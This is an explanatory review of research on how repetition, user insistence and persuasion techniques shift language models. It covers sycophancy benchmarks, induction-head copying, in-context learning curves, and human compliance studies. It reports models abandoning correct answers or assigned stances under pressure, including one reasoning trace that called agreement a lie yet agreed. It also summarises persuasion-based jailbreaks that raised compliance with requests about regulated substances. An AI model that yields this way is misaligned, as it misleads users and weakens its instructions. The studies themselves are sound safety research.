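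Geng and colleagues suggest that actions kept changing after stated positions had settled because longer conversations give a model more opportunities to adapt its actions, and because actions also depend on the demands of the task and on safety constraints. This describes the pattern more than it explains it. Another possibility is that the persuader argued about the same question the model then had to answer, whereas choosing a tool required the model to apply the conclusion to a new situation. The experiments didn't test either idea.

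Reading a long political book is closer to repetition than a conversation full of new arguments is, because the book makes the same case many times in different words. To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers hid those most closely related to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of a selected set of questions, and it still did so with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden.

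Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. Yet the ten most relevant sentences alone shifted Grok 4 on 76.7% of the questions. Either part of the text could produce most of the shift without the other, as one might expect if the book kept making the same point. DeepSeek-V3.1's shifts were much smaller and showed no clear pattern. A proper test of repetition would compare a long text that makes one argument repeatedly with an equally long text that makes it once.

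### When the user simply insists

A user who keeps saying "you're wrong" gives a model no new evidence beyond their disagreement. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the parts of such a message separately on small open models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 questions correctly in one set of 200 trivia questions. The user then replied to the same first answer with one of several follow-ups.

When the model was asked to answer again, and to keep its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, it lost five of its correct answers and fixed none of its mistakes. When it was told that its answer was wrong, but not offered another, it lost 71 correct answers and fixed 12 mistakes. When it was shown a plausible wrong answer, but not told that its own was wrong, it lost 77. Objecting without offering an alternative therefore made the model abandon about as many correct answers as naming a specific wrong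 one did, but didn't push it towards any particular answer.

Tran also kept asking about the 81 questions the model had got wrong. By the tenth turn, the model had corrected three of them. When Tran instead supplied the right answer at the third turn, the model corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The repeated request included an instruction not to change the answer without good reason, so this is a weak test of pressure. But if repetition alone made answers unstable, more than three of the 81 would probably have changed.

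*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between empty and specific challenges. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while asserting something false changed 15–34%.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test of how recent commercial models respond to a user who keeps insisting on a claim. They had one model play a user with a mistaken belief, for instance that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight, and challenge the model under test for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false fact and half a stereotype. The conversation ended if the model "collapsed", meaning that it asserted the false fact or the stereotype as a general truth.

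| Model | Collapsed by turn 5, false facts | By turn 25 | Collapsed by turn 5, stereotypes | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model never stated the correct position in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own scores may be biased, although it agreed with a human on 88% of a sample.

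These totals could only rise, because a model that had collapsed had no chance to recover. The collapse rate among the conversations still going is a better test of whether pressure wears a model down. Claude Sonnet 5 had held out on 58 of the false facts after turn 5, and it collapsed on 20 of them (34%) in the next five turns. It had held out on 28 after turn 20, and it collapsed on two of them (7%) by turn 25. Its risk of collapse therefore fell as the conversation lengthened. Gemini 3.1 Pro's risk rose at first, and it collapsed on 42 of its 49 remaining questions (86%) between turns 6 and 10. A falling rate doesn't prove that a model's resistance stays constant, because the questions on which it is most easily moved drop out first.

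The simulated user also had to introduce a new argument each turn. When Tang and colleagues replaced these tailored challenges with four prewritten ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate on false facts by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. The prewritten challenges also differed from one another, so the rate for bare repetition could be lower. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that frontier models tested in autumn 2025 gave up foundational claims, or suspended judgement on them, typically within three to eight turns, but the user in those conversations was making philosophical arguments.

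Models sometimes gave way without losing track of the facts. Some of them wrote out their reasoning in a readable trace before replying. Tang and colleagues examined traces from the point where models gave way and found the correct position still present in 50–89% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's trace described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply omitted it.

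### From opinions to instructions

A model that gives in to a user about a fact may still obey its system prompt. In *SPINE*, the system prompt contained no instruction about disagreement, so a model that gave in broke no rule. The models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes but doesn't specifically teach them to defend correct facts. If so, a commitment lasts longer when training has reinforced it directly. Only the model's general training to follow instructions would support a shop's rule against emailing customers.

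Fastowski and Kasneci also ran a second version of the experiment that relates more directly to instructions, in which the prompt asked for the true answer rather than just an answer. With ten copies of the false sentence, GPT-4o answered 81.0% of questions correctly, up from 68.7% under the original wording but still well below the 98.6% it achieved without any false sentence. The new wording made much less difference to LLaMA-2-13B, whose accuracy rose from 15.8% to 17.7%. We can't tell how many of GPT-4o's remaining errors came from neglecting the instruction and how many from treating the false sentence as reliable.

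The closest test of whether repetition alone weakens a model's commitment to an instruction is part of SYCON-Bench, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned a model a stance on each of 100 debate topics and instructed it to maintain that stance throughout the debate. The user then sent the same message four times, disagreeing with the argument without offering a counterargument and asking for the model's thoughts in about 250 words.

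The researchers recorded the turn at which each model first abandoned its stance. A score near 5 means the model almost always kept its stance through the last turn. Among the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.44. The larger Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 4.90 and 4.85. GPT-4o scored 4.67, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.47 and OpenAI's o3-mini 4.97.

Even Qwen2.5-7B doesn't seem to have been gradually worn down by repetition. It kept its assigned stance after the first objection in only 14.5% of the debates it began with that stance. It also switched between holding and not holding its stance an average of 2.63 times per debate, out of a possible four. Gradual erosion would more likely produce a single switch after several objections.

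*FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, criticises SYCON-Bench because the user never offers a good reason to change position, so a model that never changes its position scores as well as one that changes only for good reasons. But the lack of reasons is an advantage when measuring the effect of repetition alone. A bigger problem is that the model could treat a request for its thoughts as an invitation to drop the assigned stance and give its own view. SYCON-Bench also has no comparison in which the user asks for another answer without disagreeing, so some of the switching may be unrelated to the objection.

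With those reservations, the larger models kept following an instruction through four identical objections in nearly every debate. Four is few compared with what an agent might encounter. The order-processing agent, which has the same remark in forty of its records, would read more than four copies early in its run.

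## Why would repeated text move a model at all?

Repeated text can change a model's next-token probabilities in at least two ways. The model may copy, which means that a sentence becomes more probable because it is already in the context. The model may also pick up a pattern from examples in the context and apply it to a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights. An order-processing agent that has read "an email would settle this" forty times could write that remark itself just by copying. If records of emails to other customers led it to email a new customer, it would be generalising.

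### Copying feeds on itself

Language models used to get stuck writing the same sentence over and over, which people almost never do. To find out why, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a sentence's probability changes as it is repeated. For instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 3,000 sentences, taken from books and Wikipedia or made of random tokens, and repeated each one up to 100 times.

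A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies almost always raised it again, until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were already likely under the model. A model's own output tends to consist of such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating itself.

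Xu and colleagues used a small model, with 750 million parameters (weights). Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the effect in models with up to 65 billion. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating strings of random tokens also raised their probability, from near zero to close to 1. Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for random strings, and the later paper suggests that larger models and more training text may explain the difference. A random string contains no claim or argument, so persuasion can't explain why repetition makes it more probable.

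Yan and colleagues also tested how much of a sentence has to recur by keeping two tokens the same in every copy and replacing the rest with new random ones. Within several copies, the probability of the second token rose from 0 to about 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The size of the gap made little difference. Exact repetition is therefore the extreme case of a more general effect, in which any two tokens that keep occurring together become linked.

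Yan and colleagues trace this to the text that models learn from. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. An article that has mentioned Finland five times will probably mention it a sixth time. Training rewards a model for predicting such text, so raising the probability of repeated words helps it predict what a document will contain, whether or not the document is right.

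Self-reinforcement also occurs when nobody has put repeated text in the context. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) let the older model GPT2-XL write freely and counted how often it reused a token with a higher probability than the last time. This happened for 44% of tokens when the model always picked the most probable token, and for 18% under a common method of random sampling. Random sampling can break a loop before further repetition becomes more likely.

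### How a model finds the earlier copy

A model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some, called induction heads, specialise in continuing sequences that appeared earlier in the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has mentioned Michael Jordan. When "Michael" appears again, an induction head makes "Jordan" more probable than "Jackson".

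An induction head needs help from a head in an earlier layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains with the sequence A B C A B. The process has three steps:

1. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries the information that it came after B.
2. At the second B, the induction head searches the context for a token that came after a B, and finds C.
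3. The induction head passes C forward, which raises the probability that the model writes C next.

Each additional copy gives an induction head another place to find a match. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) examined these heads in GPT-2 while it processed a 65-word passage for the third time. The heads drew on the matching word in both earlier copies, 64 and 129 words back.

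Researchers can test what a head does by switching it off. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to decide whether a new string, such as XHXH, followed a pattern. Switching off one induction head made little difference, but switching off three or more, out of the model's 1,024 heads, reduced the share of patterned strings it recognised by about 75 percentage points.

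They found a similar but smaller effect for what they call repetition neurons, units outside the attention heads that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. Switching off those in the last layers reduced pattern recognition by up to 60 points. Switching off those in the middle layers affected recognition much less but still reduced repetitive writing. Recognising repetition and producing it therefore depend on partly different components.

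A model can also loop without matching earlier text. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a second mechanism that appears early in training, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. A model in this kind of loop may repeat itself even if its context contained no repetition. So when an agent writes the same line fifty times, that is weak evidence that the line has persuaded it of anything.

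### Examples as evidence for a new behaviour

Copying explains why a model would reproduce a sentence, but not why it would behave differently in a new situation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats examples as evidence about which behaviour the context calls for. It builds on work by Anil and colleagues (2024), who found that enough examples in the context can bring out behaviour that training normally suppresses.

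Their main experiments used personas that a model doesn't adopt by default, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The model read up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each followed by the persona's answer. The researchers then gave it a new question and recorded the probability it assigned to the persona's answer.

Their formula starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Let *c* be the persona, *c′* the model's usual behaviour and *x* the examples. The odds of *c* against *c′* after the examples are the odds before them multiplied by how much better *c* explains the examples than *c′* does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

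$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the examples. Call it *b*, the model's starting leaning, which is negative for a behaviour that the model would normally avoid. If each example added the same amount of evidence γ, the second term would be γ*N* after *N* examples. In earlier studies, however, additional examples had added less and less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply γ*N* by a discount, *N*^(−α), which gives

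$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The probability of the new behaviour follows from the log-odds:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

The new behaviour becomes as likely as the old one when the log-odds reach zero. Setting γ*N*^(1−α) equal to −*b* and solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the invented values *b* = −6, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the crossover is at 10^(1/0.6), or about 46 examples. The model in the last column of the table has a stronger leaning against the behaviour and crosses over at about 75.

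| Examples | Log-odds, *b* = −6 | Probability, *b* = −6 | Probability, *b* = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 10 | −3.6 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 30 | −1.4 | 20% | 3% |
| 46 | 0.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 75 | 2.0 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 97% | 82% |

The first ten examples multiply the odds of the new behaviour by about 11, but its probability rises only from 0.2% to 3%. Going from 40 to 50 examples raises the probability from 37% to 57%, although the odds only double. A tester who stopped at ten examples could easily conclude that they had almost no effect, even though the later rise in probability depends on that early increase in the odds.

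Human truth ratings follow a different curve, with most of the rise after the first showing, but the two curves may conflict less than they seem to. If *b* is 0, as it might be for a trivia statement that someone has no opinion about, the same formula gives 65% after one example and only 92% after ten, so the first example has the largest effect. The slow start appears only when a model begins with a strong leaning the other way.

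In this formula, a stronger initial leaning delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Lowering *b* from −6 to −8 raises the number of examples needed by about 60%, but as long as each example has some effect, enough of them will outweigh any fixed starting point. In these experiments the examples competed with leanings from training, and nobody tested whether a written rule, such as a system prompt, simply lowers *b*. A rule might also reduce γ by giving the model a reason to disregard the examples, which would have a different effect.

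### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the formula's predictions and the actual behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five personas. They had also pushed the model towards or away from each persona by altering its activations, which adds another term to the formula. They measured the correlation at strengths of this push that they had left out when fitting the formula. It therefore shows that the curve for one strength predicts the curve for another, but not that a formula fitted to the first 50 examples would predict behaviour at 100, which is what someone running a long task would want to know.

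The formula predicted crossover points well too, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of the experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and yes-or-no questions. One test used the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and the fit was equally good (0.98). That model took up the persona after only a few examples, so its greater size didn't make it harder to move. In another test, a model learned to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the correlation was 0.96. For personality traits that models already lean towards, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

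These figures are averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so an individual conversation could change earlier, later or more abruptly. The fit also doesn't establish that the model carries out anything like Bayes' rule internally. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent wouldn't discount them, and in the worked example would cross over at 10 examples instead of 46. The discount comes from observing models rather than from Bayes' rule, and it lets the formula fit a wide range of S-shaped curves.

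### Is an exact copy evidence?

The persona experiments used a different question for each example. If one example appeared fifty times instead, a good reasoner would count it once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) consider reports that are each right 65% of the time. If three independent reports agree on a claim that started out as likely to be true as false, the probability that it is true rises to 87%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability is 65%, the same as with one report.

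Many real cases fall between these extremes, such as three witnesses who heard the story from the same person but may have misheard it in different ways. Even moderate dependence between reports removes most of the value of the additional ones. If δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source, three agreeing reports are worth 3 independent ones when δ is 0, about 1.7 when it is 0.3, about 1.3 when it is 0.6, and exactly 1 when they are copies.

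Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models discount copies in this way in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge to check them against, and presented them as reports from invented news outlets. Each model then judged whether each claim was true, and the table shows how often it answered yes.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets |
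|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated word-for-word reprints as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted somewhat more claims after three copies, but the difference could have been due to chance. It accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Different wording is a reasonable but weak sign that reports are independent, since anyone can reword a story.

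Repeated text by itself had no effect on Llama 3.2. The model accepted the copies only when they carried the names of different outlets, so its mistake was counting each outlet as a separate source. Simple copying can't explain this, because the claim was worded the same way in both conditions. With ten copies from ten outlets, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both well below their rates with three. phi4 ran out of space before giving a verdict on some of the longer prompts, but Llama 3.2 almost never did.

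Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems with a suggested answer, for example from a calculator tool. Repeating the tool's message word for word had little further effect. A second, different message supporting the same answer did move the models, although the combined effect of the two messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the result for Llama 3.2, since the repeated message there also came from a single source.

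The same levelling-off appears in the experiment by Fastowski and Kasneci, who put up to ten copies of a false sentence before a question. Converted to log-odds, their results show that the first copy moved GPT-4o towards a wrong answer by 1.9, the second by 1.3, and the next eight by only 0.4 in total. With α at 0.4, the formula for examples predicts a shift more than ten times as large from those eight. So copies of one sentence seem to lose their effect much sooner than separate examples do. Part of the levelling-off may come from averaging across questions, because GPT-4o's answers would have changed first on the questions where it was easiest to mislead.

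### Is low surprise the same as ease?

A model has something that looks similar to processing fluency, the ease that seems to make repeated claims feel true to people. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A word with a probability of 0.03 has a surprisal of about 5 bits, and a word with a probability near 1 has almost none. The self-reinforcement experiments show that repetition lowers surprisal in models. People read predictable words faster, as *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes, and they also read a text faster the second time. Low surprisal might therefore seem to be a model's version of fluency.

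People and GPT-2 respond to repetition very differently. Vaidya and colleagues showed 100 people short passages two to four times in a row, one word at a time, and stopped them at intervals to guess the next word. On the first showing, the words that people guessed easily were largely the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single showing.

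The researchers then weakened the influence of distant words on GPT-2's attention heads in the layer where copying first appeared. This made GPT-2's guesses on later showings more like people's, so its near-perfect access to the earlier copy accounted for much of the difference between them.

Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, found a related mismatch between people and models. They tracked the eye movements of 360 people who read newspaper articles and then reread some of them. When the researchers gave a model only the current paragraph, its surprisal predicted how long people spent on each word, even during rereading. When they also gave it the earlier copy, to match what the readers had seen, surprisal fell almost to zero for every word and no longer predicted reading times. People rereading a text still slow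 down at the words that were hard the first time, even though the earlier copy makes those words easy for the model to predict.

Low surprisal also lacks the later steps in the human account, in which a person notices the ease, mistakes its source and takes it as a sign of truth. A standard model does the same amount of computation for an expected word as for a surprising one, so it saves no effort that it could notice. And a truth rating depends on a different probability. Let *s* be a statement, *c* the context and *q* a question about whether *s* is true. Copying raises

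$$P(s \mid c)$$

but a model that rates the statement as truer must have a higher value of

$$P(\text{"true"} \mid c, q)$$

Nothing in the copying mechanism requires a model to rate a statement as truer when repetition makes it more predictable. In the experiment by Bouleimen and colleagues, repetition raised the truth ratings of Gemma and Qwen but not those of GPT-5-nano. Surprisal presumably fell in all three, although nobody measured it, so low surprisal doesn't seem to be enough to make a model rate a statement as truer.

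Repetition could affect a model partly by making a statement more predictable. One test would be to make a new statement more predictable without repeating it, for instance by using a familiar sentence structure, much as an experimenter might print a claim in clearer type for human readers. If the model's truth ratings rose with predictability, that would give some support to the comparison with fluency. If ratings rose only when the statement itself had appeared before, a simpler explanation would be that the model treats the earlier appearance as a source.

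### Telling copying from inference

A rise in some behaviour after repeated text could come from either mechanism, but certain changes to the context should affect them differently.

| Change to the context | If the model copies | If the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the right answer from one example to the next | No single answer gains | Answers that fit the pattern still gain |
| Replace different examples with copies of one | That example's wording gains even more | The effect on new cases shrinks |
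| Reveal that all the reports have one source | Nothing changes | The reports count for less |

The persona experiments made the first change. The persona would say yes to half the statements and no to the other half, so a model that just copied the most frequent word would have scored no better than chance. The models scored close to 100% on new questions, which required some grasp of what the persona was like.

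An example from Yan and colleagues suggests that repetition can lead a model to copy. They showed LLaMA-65B several labelled sentences, then asked whether a new sentence about revenue falling by 5% in Finland was positive. When the examples kept pairing "Answer:" with "True", the model answered "True". The researchers think the repeated pairing probably outweighed the word "decreased" in the new sentence. A model that can infer a rule from varied examples may fall back on copying when the examples are too alike.

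For the third change, Metales and colleagues added a table showing that all three identical reports came from the same wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the false claims fell from 76% to 1%, while phi4's stayed close to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly using the reports as evidence. The result for phi4 is harder to interpret, because a model that copies and a model that draws inferences badly would both ignore the table.

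Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked more directly for the components responsible. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, they compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. They switched off each kind in 12 models while the models learned tasks from ten examples, leaving on any heads that do both jobs so that they could separate the two effects. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads did about as little harm as switching off random heads, while switching off function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. The gap widened with model size.

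This makes it less clear how to interpret the collapse that Doan and colleagues found after switching off a few induction heads, because they didn't exclude heads that do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt found that many induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, and that none change the other way. They suspect that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract skill.

The largest model in that comparison had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies use as agents have. If the trend continues, forty identical remarks about email should sway an agent less than forty records of emails to different customers, because only the records show what to do in a new case. None of these experiments directly compared these two kinds of repetition.

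## Does a small yes lead to a larger one, in people and in models?

A model's replies stay in its context, so any request it grants becomes an example of how it treats such requests. A user who expects a refusal could therefore start with a smaller request, a technique called foot-in-the-door that people have long used on one another.

### A soap survey and an ugly sign

Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without pressure* (1966) reports two field experiments in California that tested the technique. In the first, a caller asked some housewives to answer a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller asked these women and others to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the household products.

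In the second experiment, a researcher went door to door asking people to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of them for a smaller favour. This was either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or the beauty of California.

| Large request | What came before it | Share who agreed |
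|---|---|---|
| Search of the cupboards | Nothing | 22.2% |
| Search of the cupboards | A call that described the survey but asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| Search of the cupboards | The woman agreed to answer questions, but the caller never asked them | 33.3% |
| Search of the cupboards | The woman answered the questions | 52.8% |
| Large road sign | Nothing | 16.7% |
| Large road sign | A petition about California's beauty | 47.4% |
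| Large road sign | A small sign about California's beauty | 47.6% |
| Large road sign | A petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Large road sign | A small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |

A call that asked for nothing raised agreement by less than six percentage points, so familiarity with the caller explains little of the effect. Agreeing to answer questions, without then having to answer them, may have had some effect. Agreement in that group was 11 points higher than among women who had received no earlier call, but each group had only 36 women, so the difference was four women.

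The second experiment gives more evidence about the role of the topic. People who had been asked to sign a petition about California's beauty were nearly three times as likely to accept the road sign as people who had been asked for nothing. The petition offered no argument for safe driving and no practice at displaying signs, and a different person made the second request, so something about the earlier favour itself seems to have mattered.

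### A smaller effect than the first results suggested

Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments that followed and found an average correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one. They called the effect small even under the best conditions. If the two groups are the same size and half of all participants agree, a correlation of 0.17 means 58.5% agree after a small request and 41.5% agree without one. The correlation was about 0.32 for answering the soap questions and about 0.59 for the small safe-driving sign. A year earlier, Beaman and colleagues had also found a real but weak effect in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*.

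*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of the original 1966 study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. A study needs about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 17 percentage points, so a single failure is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. But the replication doesn't support the very large effects found in 1966.

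### Why would a small yes matter?

Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who grants a small request may start to see themselves as someone who does that kind of thing. This became the self-perception account, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from what they do. For example, someone who signs a petition concludes that they support good causes, and so agrees when a stranger later asks to put a road sign in their yard.

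Under the consistency account, people instead feel pressure to act in line with a position they have already taken, whether or not their view of themselves has changed. This pressure should be strongest when the second request closely resembles the first, which would explain why 76.0% accepted a large safe-driving sign after a small one. Self-perception better explains why a petition about scenery had any effect, though both mechanisms could be at work.

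*To comply or not comply* (Snyder and Cunningham, 1975) tested a further prediction of the self-perception account. If agreeing to a request makes people see themselves as helpful, refusing one should make them see themselves as unhelpful. The researchers telephoned 30 people and asked them to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would agree to do. They asked 32 others to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Agreement was highest among people first asked to do the short survey and lowest among those first asked to do the long one, as the account predicts.

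Other evidence is less favourable to the self-perception account, which predicts that a first favour should have a larger effect when it takes more effort, because it reveals more about the person. Dillard and colleagues found no such relationship and judged the theory seriously flawed. They did find that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, which makes sense if people who receive a reward attribute their agreement to it. After a later field experiment, reported in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, Dillard (1990) concluded that people might still be drawing some inference about themselves, but had reservations about the strict version of the theory.

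The effect also seems to need a prosocial cause, such as a charity or public safety. Using the same cause for both requests may matter less. In *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, Seligman and colleagues (1976) found that sharing an issue made no difference to compliance, though they had expected the technique to work only when the requests shared one.

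Burger (1999), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that following a small request with a larger one sets off several psychological processes at once. Some raise compliance, and others, such as resentment of the pressure, lower it. This would explain why the technique works in some experiments and fails in similar ones.

### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. Someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the best-known experiment, which Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, researchers asked students to spend two years as volunteer counsellors for young offenders. When the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half of them agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who heard only the smaller request.

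This result has held up better than the original foot-in-the-door result. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment. They put the same questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost the same pattern, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

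Across many experiments, however, the average effect is again small. In *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) report a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and people saying yes. The correlation with whether people then did what they had agreed to do was 0.052 and not significant. People may agree to a request and not follow through, so an experiment that counts only promises can overstate a technique's effect.

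The usual explanation is reciprocity. The requester makes a concession by asking for less, and the other person feels obliged to make one too. Cialdini's control groups supported this, because the technique worked only if people had refused the large request and saw the smaller one as a concession from the same requester. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, summarises later reviews, which found that the effect reverses if a different person makes the second request, unless the first requester stays present. Snyder and Cunningham found the same reversal with their long survey. Without a concession to return, people who have just refused one request are apparently more likely to refuse the next.

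Both agreeing to an earlier request and refusing one can make people more likely to comply with a later request, but under different conditions. Researchers who experiment on models have to specify which of these conditions they are reproducing.

### Seven persuasion principles and three models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on models, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested the seven principles of persuasion from *Influence*, a book by Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. They used three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended with a request for help in making a regulated substance.

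The researchers chose six substances for which the models sometimes helped and sometimes refused. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | With persuasion |
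|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A remark that other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A sign that time was running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
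| Reciprocity | Greater effort by the user on the model's behalf | 24% | 31% |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all three models under all seven principles, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Dolan (2026) points out in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that these figures include partial help, so 83% is not the share of conversations in which a model gave complete instructions.

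A pilot study had found even larger effects in an older model, GPT-4o mini. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked it to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%. When the model had first produced a milder insult, it then produced the harsher one every time. *Call Me A Jerk* gives the control rate as 19% in one passage and 10% in another, but the increase is very large either way.

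The commitment principle is a version of the foot-in-the-door technique. Its effect in the main study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, more than twice the average effect in people. That is surprising if the same process is responsible, because the technique seems to work on people only when the request serves a good cause, and the requests in this study were ones a model ought to refuse.

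The choice of borderline requests also affects how to read the figures. An increase from 47% to 83% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 5.5. If a model granted a request 1% of the time, the same multiplier would raise compliance only to about 5%. The experiment doesn't show whether the multiplier would be the same for such a request, or whether an earlier yes has any effect on requests that a model always refuses.

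### What else the earlier answer might do

In the published example of the commitment test, the control is the target request with nothing before it. The persuasive version puts another request and its answer, both on a closely related subject, before the target request. The two versions therefore differ in at least four ways that could raise compliance.

One explanation is consistency, which gives the principle its name. Having helped once, the model acts in line with that help. Another is topic priming, in which an exchange about chemistry makes a further chemistry question look like part of an ordinary technical discussion. The earlier answer is also an example of how the assistant responds to such requests, and a model that can learn from examples can follow it without any tendency to be consistent. The answer to the easier request may also contain much of the information needed to answer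 the harder one.

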